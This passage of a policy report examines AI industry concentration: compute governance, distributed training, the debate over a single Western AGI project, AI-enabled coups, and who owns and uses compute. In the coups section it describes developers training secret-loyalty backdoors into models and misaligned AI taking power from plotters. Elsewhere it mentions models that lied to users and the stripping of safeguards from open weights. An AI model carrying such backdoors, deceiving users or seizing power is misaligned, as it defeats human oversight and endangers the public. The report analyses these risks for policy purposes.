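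Safety advocates who make this argument say that regulators need to act before a model is in use to deal with the worst risks. One copy of a finished model runs on relatively few chips, so regulators would struggle to find every copy. Thieves could steal the model, and a harmful result, such as a design for a pathogen, could spread far beyond the person who asked for it. Training a frontier model is much harder to hide than running a copy of one.

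**Detectability** comes from the size of the equipment. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before counting storage and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Detectability depends almost entirely on training runs being large and in one place. A satellite photograph can show a data centre but not what its computers are doing, so a regulator also needs information from the owner.

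**Excludability** means whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can use it without taking it from anyone else. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Excluding someone from compute works best when there are few suppliers, because a buyer refused by one has few others to try. It also works best against people who need a lot of chips, since anyone who needs only one can buy it in a computer shop.

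Computing power is quantifiable because chips are easy to count and their speed is easy to measure, so a regulator can set a numerical threshold. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which would have cost about $100 million or more in rented computing. Such a threshold is useful only while the amount of computing tracks what a model can do, as it roughly does for large general models. A small specialised model can also be dangerous, and the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained on biological sequence data.

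**Supply chain concentration** supports the other three properties. A government that wants to locate advanced chips can start with TSMC and Nvidia instead of millions of customers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules for these chips could exempt phones, laptops and games consoles.

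Regulators could use these properties in several ways. An international registry could record every transfer of an AI chip, from the factory onwards. Governments could buy most of the leading chips and release them at a pace they thought safe. Chip designers could make chips that cannot start a very large training run until several parties approve it cryptographically. Sastry and colleagues present these as possibilities to investigate and call the controls built into chips highly speculative. They also warn that the same powers could help governments suppress dissent or large companies capture their regulators.

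None of the four properties strictly requires a small number of developers. If TSMC made chips for fifty AI companies, a registry would still record where each chip went. The argument for few developers is mainly about regulators' workload. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that expensive training has the advantage of limiting how many companies build frontier models, which gives regulators less to do and lets them leave harmless developers alone. An agency with 100 qualified inspectors could assign twenty to each of five developers, but only two to each of fifty.

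### Using concentration and seeking it

Armstrong and colleagues see having fewer developers as good in itself, at least in most versions of their model, and would encourage mergers, whereas Askell and colleagues take no position on the ideal number of developers and ask how existing ones could cooperate.

Sastry and colleagues mostly propose using the industry's concentration while it exists. They discuss ways to spread access to compute as well as restrict it, and not all 19 of them endorse every idea in the paper. Kembery also sees advantages for regulators in the current concentration, but thinks more people should be able to build models if that can be done safely.

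Other writers actively seek concentration. Several have proposed a "CERN for AI", an international project that would pool countries' money and computing, as European governments did for particle physics. Sastry and colleagues explain that if each new frontier developer brings large fixed costs for safety and security, one well-guarded institution may be cheaper to protect than ten. They say it could also pause when a member raised concerns. But they add that such a project could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that there is no agreement on how to govern it.

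In a harsher version of this argument, one company forces the industry to concentrate. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs". Altman's description of the idea does not mean he supports it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards but also says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

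That combination is at least coherent. According to the racing argument, developers lack assurance that their competitors are not cutting corners. A common standard gives them some of that assurance without requiring any of them to leave the market, though somebody has to check that they comply.

### The objection from proliferation

Compute governance works only while dangerous models need a lot of compute. Kembery argues that regulators have built their plans on this assumption, which he calls the "Big Compute" paradigm, and that it may not last. He describes an alternative, "Proliferation", in which more models are small, hidden from regulators, improved after training, trained on scattered computers or published with open weights.

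Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every 8.4 months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.7 each year. Chip performance per dollar also improves by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost around $100,000 in five years. The margin of error on the halving time runs from 5.3 to 13 months, so the five-year reduction could be anywhere from about 180-fold to nearly 19,000-fold.

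Users can also improve a model without retraining it. Kembery cites research in which better prompting and similar techniques produced gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, for less than 1% of the cost. If the developer has published the weights, users can remove the model's safeguards. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers did this to one of Meta's models with $200 and a single GPU. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, the developer can't cut off access to it as it could if the model ran only on its own computers.

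Sastry and colleagues answer by separating absolute capability from relative capability. The cost of matching today's best model falls every year, but the cost of building each new leading model keeps rising as long as larger scale keeps improving models. New dangers should therefore appear first at a few large companies, where regulators can see them. If costs fall fourfold a year, a capability that first costs $100 million takes about 3.3 years to fall to $1 million. Governments could use that time to prepare, for instance by directing large amounts of compute to cyberdefence or protection against biological attacks.

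This is a good reply to the claim that compute governance is pointless, but the protection it describes is temporary. A model that can help someone make a pandemic virus is still dangerous after a better model appears. Whether three years is enough depends on how quickly society can build defences, and some dangers may have no good defence.

Training can also be spread across different locations. This was a minor concern when Kembery wrote. Akash, a marketplace for scattered computing, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while Stability AI, a mid-sized developer, might have owned 5,400. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, took the possibility more seriously because new training methods need much less communication between chips. They distinguished a developer that divides its training among several clusters from a community whose members contribute their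 own machines. By then, start-ups had trained models across continents, but these had at most 10 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020.

A developer could exploit this by dividing one run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption of large clusters "increasingly fragile" and warns that within a decade regulators could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training. It also discusses a broader objection from Mueller, a sceptic who argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general.

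*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the newest direct reply, recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protection, and thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. Kryś and colleagues also think that export controls remain useful. Chip tracking and export controls can work even when chips are spread across many sites, as long as the chips come from a few factories. If training spreads out, detection will probably weaken first, while the concentrated supply chain could support some oversight for longer.

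Even that would fail if developers no longer needed specialised chips. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes a method intended to avoid the compute bottleneck by letting networks of smaller actors train capable models on consumer hardware. Many critics of the industry would welcome this, but it would remove much of what compute governance depends on.

As fallbacks, Kembery suggests that developers could give outsiders graded access to a model instead of publishing its weights, and that computing marketplaces could ask large customers to identify themselves. He admits that customers who object may go elsewhere. If dangerous models could eventually run on hardware as weak as a smartphone, regulators would have to supervise almost every device, a task he calls "colossal and impossible".

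## The safety argument against concentrating AI development

The racing model assumes that the first team to build advanced AI wins an enormous prize. Anyone who accepts this assumption has reason to want fewer teams in the race, but also to fear the team that wins. Some people concerned with catastrophic risk are more worried about the winner than about the race itself.

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has done much of the work on this argument. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar ask what would change if the US government merged the country's AGI projects or shut down all but the leader. They treat "Western" as roughly American because they expect no serious contenders outside the United States and China. They define a single project as one organisation doing all the pre-training, so five companies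 that all need a regulator's approval for large training runs still count as five.

### One project or several

A single project would have no Western rivals to race against. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to reduce racing, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can compete with each other, and the government could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem responsible. Companies may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

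A commenter on the post noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers, himself included, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted against relying on customers, but only slightly, because he doubted that a government-led project would do better by default.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. As in the racing model, it depends on the size of the lead. Pooling all American compute might widen that lead, which would give the United States time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own compute, or try to slow American development, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had centralised to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause. Davidson and Hadshar don't know which effects would dominate, but they guess that the race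 would intensify.

A single project might not even be faster. Xavier O'Rourke, commenting on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about staff, data and failed training runs, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-run one. O'Rourke thought the best of several competitors would probably be better run than a single project, and Hadshar tentatively agreed. Another commenter thought that if centralising slowed development a lot, that would be the best argument for it, because it would leave more time for alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

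Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No other Western organisation would have both the expertise to detect its wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. It could keep its best systems to itself, whereas competing companies have to sell theirs. It would also be closer to the government, since the president can pay more attention to one project than to five. They think this would leave fewer people with any influence over the future and make a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely.

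One commenter doubted that a monopolist would hoard its systems when it could charge so much for them. The authors replied that it could sell weaker models at a large mark-up and keep the strongest for its own use.

How much worse a single project would be depends on its design and on how far power would concentrate without one. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbid the project to lobby or invest in the media. Davidson has suggested confining the project to pre-training and safety work. He and Hadshar think such rules are weaker constraints than competition because a project can drop them without going out of business. They had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules.

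Davidson and Hadshar also reject the argument that centralisation is inevitable. As in the fixed-cost model, the market can support two projects if revenue is more than twice the cost of training. A leader might still pull ahead by using its AI to improve its AI. Davidson and Hadshar would respond with outside oversight and cheap public access to models near the frontier. They would also require the leader to sell competitors the weights of models built with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

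They couldn't decide whether a single project would have better information security than several. It would give attackers fewer systems to break into, and it would have more money for security and closer protection from the government. But it would also attract more serious attacks, and it might be larger than the companies it replaced. In Hadshar's example, a national project with 1,000 employees replaces three companies with 100 each, and a foreign agency could try to recruit any of the 1,000.

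A commenter replied with invented numbers. Suppose that hackers have a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. If they split their effort among three projects and have a 33% chance against each, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. Hadshar answered that several projects need only be secure enough, not as secure as one. She thought the government could secure between two and five projects against foreign intelligence agencies.

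Another critic said that the comparison should hold capability fixed, because a model of a given capability is equally worth stealing whoever owns it, and that a central project would guard it better. The authors replied that the decision to centralise would itself convince China that AGI mattered above everything else. This reply is weaker if China's leaders already believe that.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but stress that they are very uncertain. They say they could be wrong if only a single project can be kept secure, if regulation fails to restrain racing, or if China can't keep up. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between one project and several. A good version of either depends on the US government doing its job well.

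### Takeover risk and the number of gambles

Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. One commenter thought the whole argument depended on this estimate, because people can misuse an AI only if they can control it. If an AI takeover is likely, he argued, the quality of the first project matters far more than the number of projects, and almost any human ruler would be better than none.

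Whether centralising reduces overall risk depends on how likely takeover is, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that centralising removes a tenth of the takeover risk but adds three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts takeover risk above 30% should then support centralising, and someone who puts it below 30% should oppose it. At 50%, centralising removes five points of takeover risk, which outweighs the three points of added dictatorship risk, but at 10% it removes only one.

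Hadshar challenged the first assumption, arguing that centralising may raise the risk of takeover if it makes the race with China worse. In that case, a higher estimate of the risk is no reason to centralise. She also doubted that a human dictatorship would always be better than an AI one, and thought that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. Her point about China is stronger, but it depends on a forecast of Chinese policy.

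A different objection is that each additional project adds risk, even if nobody is racing. The commenter who raised it compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems. If each draw has an independent 5% chance of disaster, five projects carry a 23% risk. He believed that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so an aligned system built three months before a misaligned one would not help much.

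Davidson replied that a single responsible company might make the whole industry safer. It could solve alignment and share the solution, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods lead to AI that seeks power. It could also show that a safe approach is commercially viable, which would leave its competitors without an excuse for not adopting one.

Suppose each project has a 40% chance of building an aligned system. With five independent projects, the chance that all succeed is 1%, while the chance that at least one does is 92%. With a single project, both chances are 40%. The case for one project therefore depends on whether one failure is fatal or one success is enough. In practice the projects would not be independent, because companies that train models in similar ways will tend to fail together. This moves both figures towards 40% and makes the number of projects matter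 less.

The commenter doubted that companies would hand valuable secrets to competitors and saw no sign that they were competing on safety. Davidson, who was also uncertain, thought the good apple would win for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. In a later comment, he said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

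### Unchecked power and AI-enabled coups

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues against a single AI project without trying to give a balanced view. He grants that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on safety standards, and that centralising may even be the best option available. But he fears that well-meaning people will see the benefits of taking control and overlook what is wrong with it.

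Cotton-Barratt compares a dominant AGI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that gives its owner power over everyone else. Gaining that much power would be illegitimate whatever the owner intended, because everyone else would lose their say. Persuading people or selling them things is different because they can refuse. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not living at another's mercy, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. He thinks that a coalition of countries would be better than one company, but that it would still need the consent of their citizens.

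He also suggests why power corrupts. Most people have some selfish motives, and society keeps these in check by rewarding decent behaviour and punishing bad behaviour. Over time this pressure changes what people want as well as what they do. Someone with enough power no longer feels it, and hears less criticism because others are afraid to speak. People willing to act badly to get power are also more likely to end up with it. Having three AI projects would ease much of his concern, since they could punish each other's misconduct and would have to compete for customers, although they might collude.

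Cotton-Barratt's argument holds only if an AI project can dominate the world. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) examines how a small group could gain that much power. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state, and the public to go along, and any of them could refuse. In August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within days. If AI systems can fight, plan and administer, a would-be dictator no longer needs these people's cooperation.

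This could happen in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. A developer could train a secret loyalty (a hidden bias or backdoor that favours a small group) into its models and wait for the armed forces to adopt them. Or a few people with sole access to the best systems could use them to out-plan everyone else or design new weapons. A single project makes secret loyalties easier to hide because fewer independent experts could find them. But Davidson and Hadshar note that fierce competition can also help a plotter, by giving a chief executive an excuse to skip checks.

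A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. As a commenter on the coups work pointed out, plotters would have to trust their AI with seizing power and could not easily have other people monitor it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. If so, concentration of power adds to takeover risk, and the trade-off between the two is less simple than in the break-even example.

The danger depends on AI being able to replace soldiers and officials, and on institutions allowing it to. If AI only advises them, their ability to refuse orders remains a check on those in power.

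### The open-source version

Howard (2023) expressed a similar fear in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, but came from the opposite tradition. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches deep learning. The essay responded to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developers of the most capable models.

He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. The only way to prevent misuse is to offer people a restricted service instead of the model itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The people inside the company still have the full model. If AI turns out to be only moderately useful, this does little damage. If it becomes the most powerful technology in history, as feared in the white paper, the paper's proposals would give a few companies, and the board that licenses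 them, power over everyone else.

Howard expected some of those left out to steal the weights and others to train their own models. He put the cost of training at about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Training a frontier model has since become too expensive for most of them.

Howard also says that controls on AI cannot work, because people can copy weights and train models together over the internet. This is in tension with his warning that controls would concentrate power. He can reply that controls that are easy to evade would mainly exclude people who obey the law, leaving the technology to large companies, governments and criminals.

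He would regulate the use of AI instead of its development. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and laboratories and DNA printers would get better protection. He would leave powerful models open so that the many people who want to defend society could use them. He thought there was time to learn before legislating, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. That estimate looks far too low in 2026.

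Howard's case for openness depends on defenders being able to keep up with attackers. In computer security they often can, because anyone who finds a flaw can help to fix it. But a new pathogen might kill millions before defenders had a vaccine, even if they far outnumbered the attackers. His proposal to protect the laboratories would help only if society carried it out before the models became dangerous.

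The programmer Armin Ronacher made a narrower argument for open access in June 2026. He accepts that some restrictions may be defensible, but objects that AI companies stop open-source developers from learning from their models after training those models on public works.

### Different meanings of power

The critics of corporate power and the safety researchers both object to concentration, but they worry about different kinds of power. The AI Now Institute is concerned with OpenAI's unaccountable power today, its link to Microsoft's monopoly and the technology industry's business model. It regards moral questions about hypothetical worlds as a distraction. Davidson, Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt worry about a group that could overrule everyone else, by force if necessary. No company can do that yet, but they fear that one might quickly and permanently gain that ability.

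Competition law is an obvious remedy for market power. A court could separate a cloud company from its model-building arm, which would give start-ups a more neutral supplier but leave the number of frontier projects unchanged. Preventing a coup would instead require inspectors to search models for secret loyalties and the armed forces to avoid relying on systems that one person controls.

The critics' case and the safety case differ most over government ownership. A national project would meet one of the critics' complaints by taking AI out of private hands, but it would also unite the state with the AI developer, which is what Davidson and Hadshar fear most. Three evenly matched companies would reassure Cotton-Barratt a good deal, but a critic of corporate power would still consider them an oligopoly.

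Both groups could support a rule that made the leading developer sell access to near-frontier models at a low price. Customers and smaller companies would depend less on one supplier, and no small group would be so far ahead of everyone else. Releasing model weights openly would reduce both the dependence and the lead further, but nobody could withdraw the weights if a model proved dangerous.

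## How concentrated the industry is, and how far scale explains it

Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, but they use much of it for advertising and search or rent it to outside customers. OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the best models but own hardly any compute. How concentrated the industry looks depends on whether one counts chip owners, the developers that use the chips, or model sales.

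### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Companies do not publish full lists of the chips they buy, so these figures are estimates. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI uses earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have delivered. It uses the same kinds of evidence to estimate who bought them, then converts the totals to H100-equivalents. Because the totals and the buyers' shares are uncertain, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and reports the median. The count leaves out chips smuggled into China and includes some that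 have reached a buyer but are not yet running.

Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company that owns it. If OpenAI rents another 100,000 chips from Oracle, Oracle's share goes up and OpenAI's stays the same. Some of the rise from 63% to 71% may therefore reflect the rapid growth of developers that rent. The hyperscalers still gain, because they decide who rents the chips next when a contract ends.

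These shares allow a rough calculation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Google's quarter contributes 625 points and Meta's tenth contributes 100. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together have about 36%, which adds about 432 points if their shares are equal and more if they aren't. The five companies therefore contribute at least about 1,150 points. US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, and the HHI for ownership of AI compute is probably below that.

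### Who uses the compute

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference. The last column is each developer's share of the combined total.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
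| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its computing over several years. That capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about 17-fold by Epoch AI's calculation. Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips between their AI labs and the rest of their businesses, so their ranges are wide. Google DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

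Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them, based on the September medians. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and their share was 51%. The rest of the world's compute probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generators, scientific models, and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram or YouTube.

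The leaders' share is probably rising. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's was growing even faster. To illustrate, Epoch supposes that the two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute, and that their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Long before then, they would be competing for nearly every new chip, so their growth would have to slow unless world chip production sped up.

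### One set of figures, two verdicts

If the five developers are the whole market, the squares of their shares in the table add up to about 2,220 (809 + 668 + 377 + 264 + 101), well into the highly concentrated range. If the market is all the world's AI compute, 16 million H100-equivalents, the five have shares of 4% to 11%, and the squares add up to about 325. Other users would add at most about 240 points if none of them is bigger than SpaceXAI.

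The higher score is a better guide to who could train the next leading model, since a company that uses its chips to recommend videos is not competing to do that. But it leaves out DeepSeek and every other developer outside the five. Adding five more developers with 200,000 H100-equivalents each would lower the score to about 1,680, which is below the threshold, so an argument from either side that rests on the exact number is weak.

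Sales of models are harder still to measure. Competition authorities usually define a market, calculate each company's share, and then judge whether any of them has market power. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines four measures of share: turnover, tokens processed, downloads and web traffic. Companies deploy models in so many ways that it is hard to find data covering the whole market or to combine figures from different sources. For example, a bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines for a year might add one to the download count and nothing to any developer's turnover. Thomas argues that when nobody can calculate the shares, the three steps merge into a single inquiry into how competition works. He calls for more research, especially surveys.

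Open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens that passed through Vercel's AI Gateway in August 2026, their first majority there (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). The gateway lets programmers send requests to many different models, so it probably attracts people who shop around, and it misses customers who deal directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper. If their tokens cost a fifth as much as the others, 56% of the tokens would bring in about 20% of the money.

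Nathan Lambert, who maintains a public dashboard of such data, calls the existing measurements "incredibly imprecise". In *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026), he relies mainly on three start-ups that run open-weight models for customers, because he has not seen the hyperscalers break down usage by type of model.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, as companies must before first selling shares to the American public, and amended it twice in November. The filings describe a frontier developer's contracts in unusual detail.

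Anthropic has promised to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by mid-2033, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the Google figure was $114.5 billion a week earlier.

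Anthropic owes these minimums even if it does not use the capacity. It can end the contracts only if a supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. However, it can drop any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

The three minimums total $276.2 billion. That is about 31% of the $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, that Anthropic reported on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, although either company can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceXAI, which had looked like the best example of a developer that did not need the cloud companies, is now something like a cloud company itself, and one of its largest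 customers is a competitor.

These contracts support the AI Now Institute's claim that developers depend on a few suppliers, and Anthropic says the same. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company told investors its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with it, and could "prioritize their own compute needs" or learn about its business from the capacity it orders. All three are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models.

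The suppliers' power comes from owning the computers, not from their investments, which give them little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the strategic partners mostly hold shares with no general voting rights. A company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust with no financial stake will elect most of the directors.

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence by leasing computing equipment more directly, in data centres that partners build and manage for it. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. This would give Anthropic more control over its compute, but only a company that can commit to sums that large can do it.

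Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute and infrastructure costs, which went from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later, according to Zinner. In the fixed-cost model, an industry can support more firms if its gross profit grows faster than its costs, but one company's accounts can't show that the whole market is growing that way.

The improvement has not been steady either. In the third quarter of 2026 the share was about 58%, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. It blamed the loss mainly on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts. This price difference puts new entrants at a disadvantage, because few suppliers would sign a ten-year contract with a company that might not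 last that long.

### Circular financing and the next bust

Critics object that cloud companies investing in their own customers is circular financing, in which a supplier's money comes back to it as sales.

Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other requirements. In April, Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, to be released in stages as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones.

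If Anthropic drew all this money, Google would have supplied $30 billion, or 25% of the $121.3 billion minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Amazon would have supplied $20 billion, or 18% of its $110.0 billion minimum. Both companies also invested in earlier years, but most of what Anthropic has promised them will have to come from its customers or other investors.

When a cloud company both invests in an AI lab and sells it computing, the two share risk. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from the rising value of its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its minimum contract with Anthropic also makes up about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division had signed by the end of September 2026. If Anthropic failed, Amazon could lose both the share value and the contract, and be left with empty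 data centres. OpenAI has a similar tie to Microsoft, which is one of its investors and, according to Cape Fear Advisors, received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (roughly what OpenAI spends on serving customers).

A fall in demand would strain a developer's finances, because it has to keep paying suppliers while its customers can leave. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of its contracts let customers cut back or stop with little or no notice. Anthropic owes payments of $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

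Anthropic's $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover nearly two years of such payments if it had no revenue, not counting salaries and other costs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he plans capacity around a cautious growth forecast that he expects to beat about nine times out of ten. Smaller developers are unlikely to have comparable reserves.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) that an AI crash like the earlier railway crashes could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Many American railways failed in the 1890s, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined them into a few large systems. In AI, the most likely buyers would be companies with large profits from other businesses, mostly the hyperscalers. They would also have losses, but unlike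 a pure AI developer, they could survive on advertising, software and retail.

A bust could also help newcomers. After the dot-com crash, bankrupt telecoms companies left behind a lot of cheap optical fibre, which later internet firms used. A glut of second-hand AI chips might help newcomers in the same way, although the chips would lose their value much faster than fibre did. Wheeler's outcome seems more likely if the companies that already own the data centres take over the failed developers' contracts and staff.

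### What else could explain the concentration

Some of the industry's concentration is older than the pursuit of scale in language models, although bigger models have since widened the largest companies' lead. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were already the largest cloud companies before ChatGPT. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI guesses that only about half of that goes to their frontier labs. The two companies use much of the rest to choose which advertisements and posts to show people, which would take a lot of computing even without chatbots.

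**Chip software** is another possible cause of concentration, mainly among chipmakers. Programmers have written a great deal of AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its own chips, and moving that code to another maker's chips takes work. This helps to explain Nvidia's dominance, but not why there are so few frontier developers, since any of them can rent Nvidia chips. The largest developers can also use other chips. Google has its own, and Anthropic spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, using software that it says took "years of significant investment to build". A smaller company would struggle to pay for that, so the difficulty of moving away from CUDA adds to the advantage of being large.

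Access to customers has mattered less for developing advanced AI than one might expect. Microsoft and Amazon have huge numbers of business customers, but Epoch AI considers their internal AI labs much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable customer base when they started. Access to customers does help Microsoft and Amazon earn money from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which they sell access to on their own clouds. Epoch AI thinks counting the computing power used for this might raise each developer's computing total by about a quarter.

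Exclusive data so far explains little of the industry's concentration. xAI rose quickly to near the top of the rankings even though it had far fewer user conversations to learn from than OpenAI. Data may matter more in fields such as medicine or engineering, where hospitals and manufacturers hold records that no developer can collect from the web.

Acquisitions have removed some competitors. But Korinek and Vipra suspected that rising costs helped push Inflection AI, Adept and Character.AI into their deals in 2024. If so, blocking those deals would have kept the three companies formally independent without giving them the money to compete.

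Access to capital is the best rival explanation, though it is hard to separate from scale. High costs would exclude nobody if every capable team could raise $50 billion, but investors give sums like that to very few companies and favour those with fast-growing revenue. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. In November it set terms for a share sale worth up to $64 billion. A new entrant would have to match Anthropic's spending on chips and also persuade investors to wait through years of losses.

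Scale therefore explains the small number of frontier developers fairly well, as long as investors stay as selective as they have been. It explains much less about the chip makers and cloud companies, whose market positions rest partly on older businesses and on specialised manufacturing that took decades to develop.

### Whether scale still pays

Scale can keep competitors out only if it still produces better models. Varoquaux and colleagues gave examples of tasks where it no longer did, such as outlining organs in medical scans. On harder problems, the largest developers' models made major progress in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

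METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

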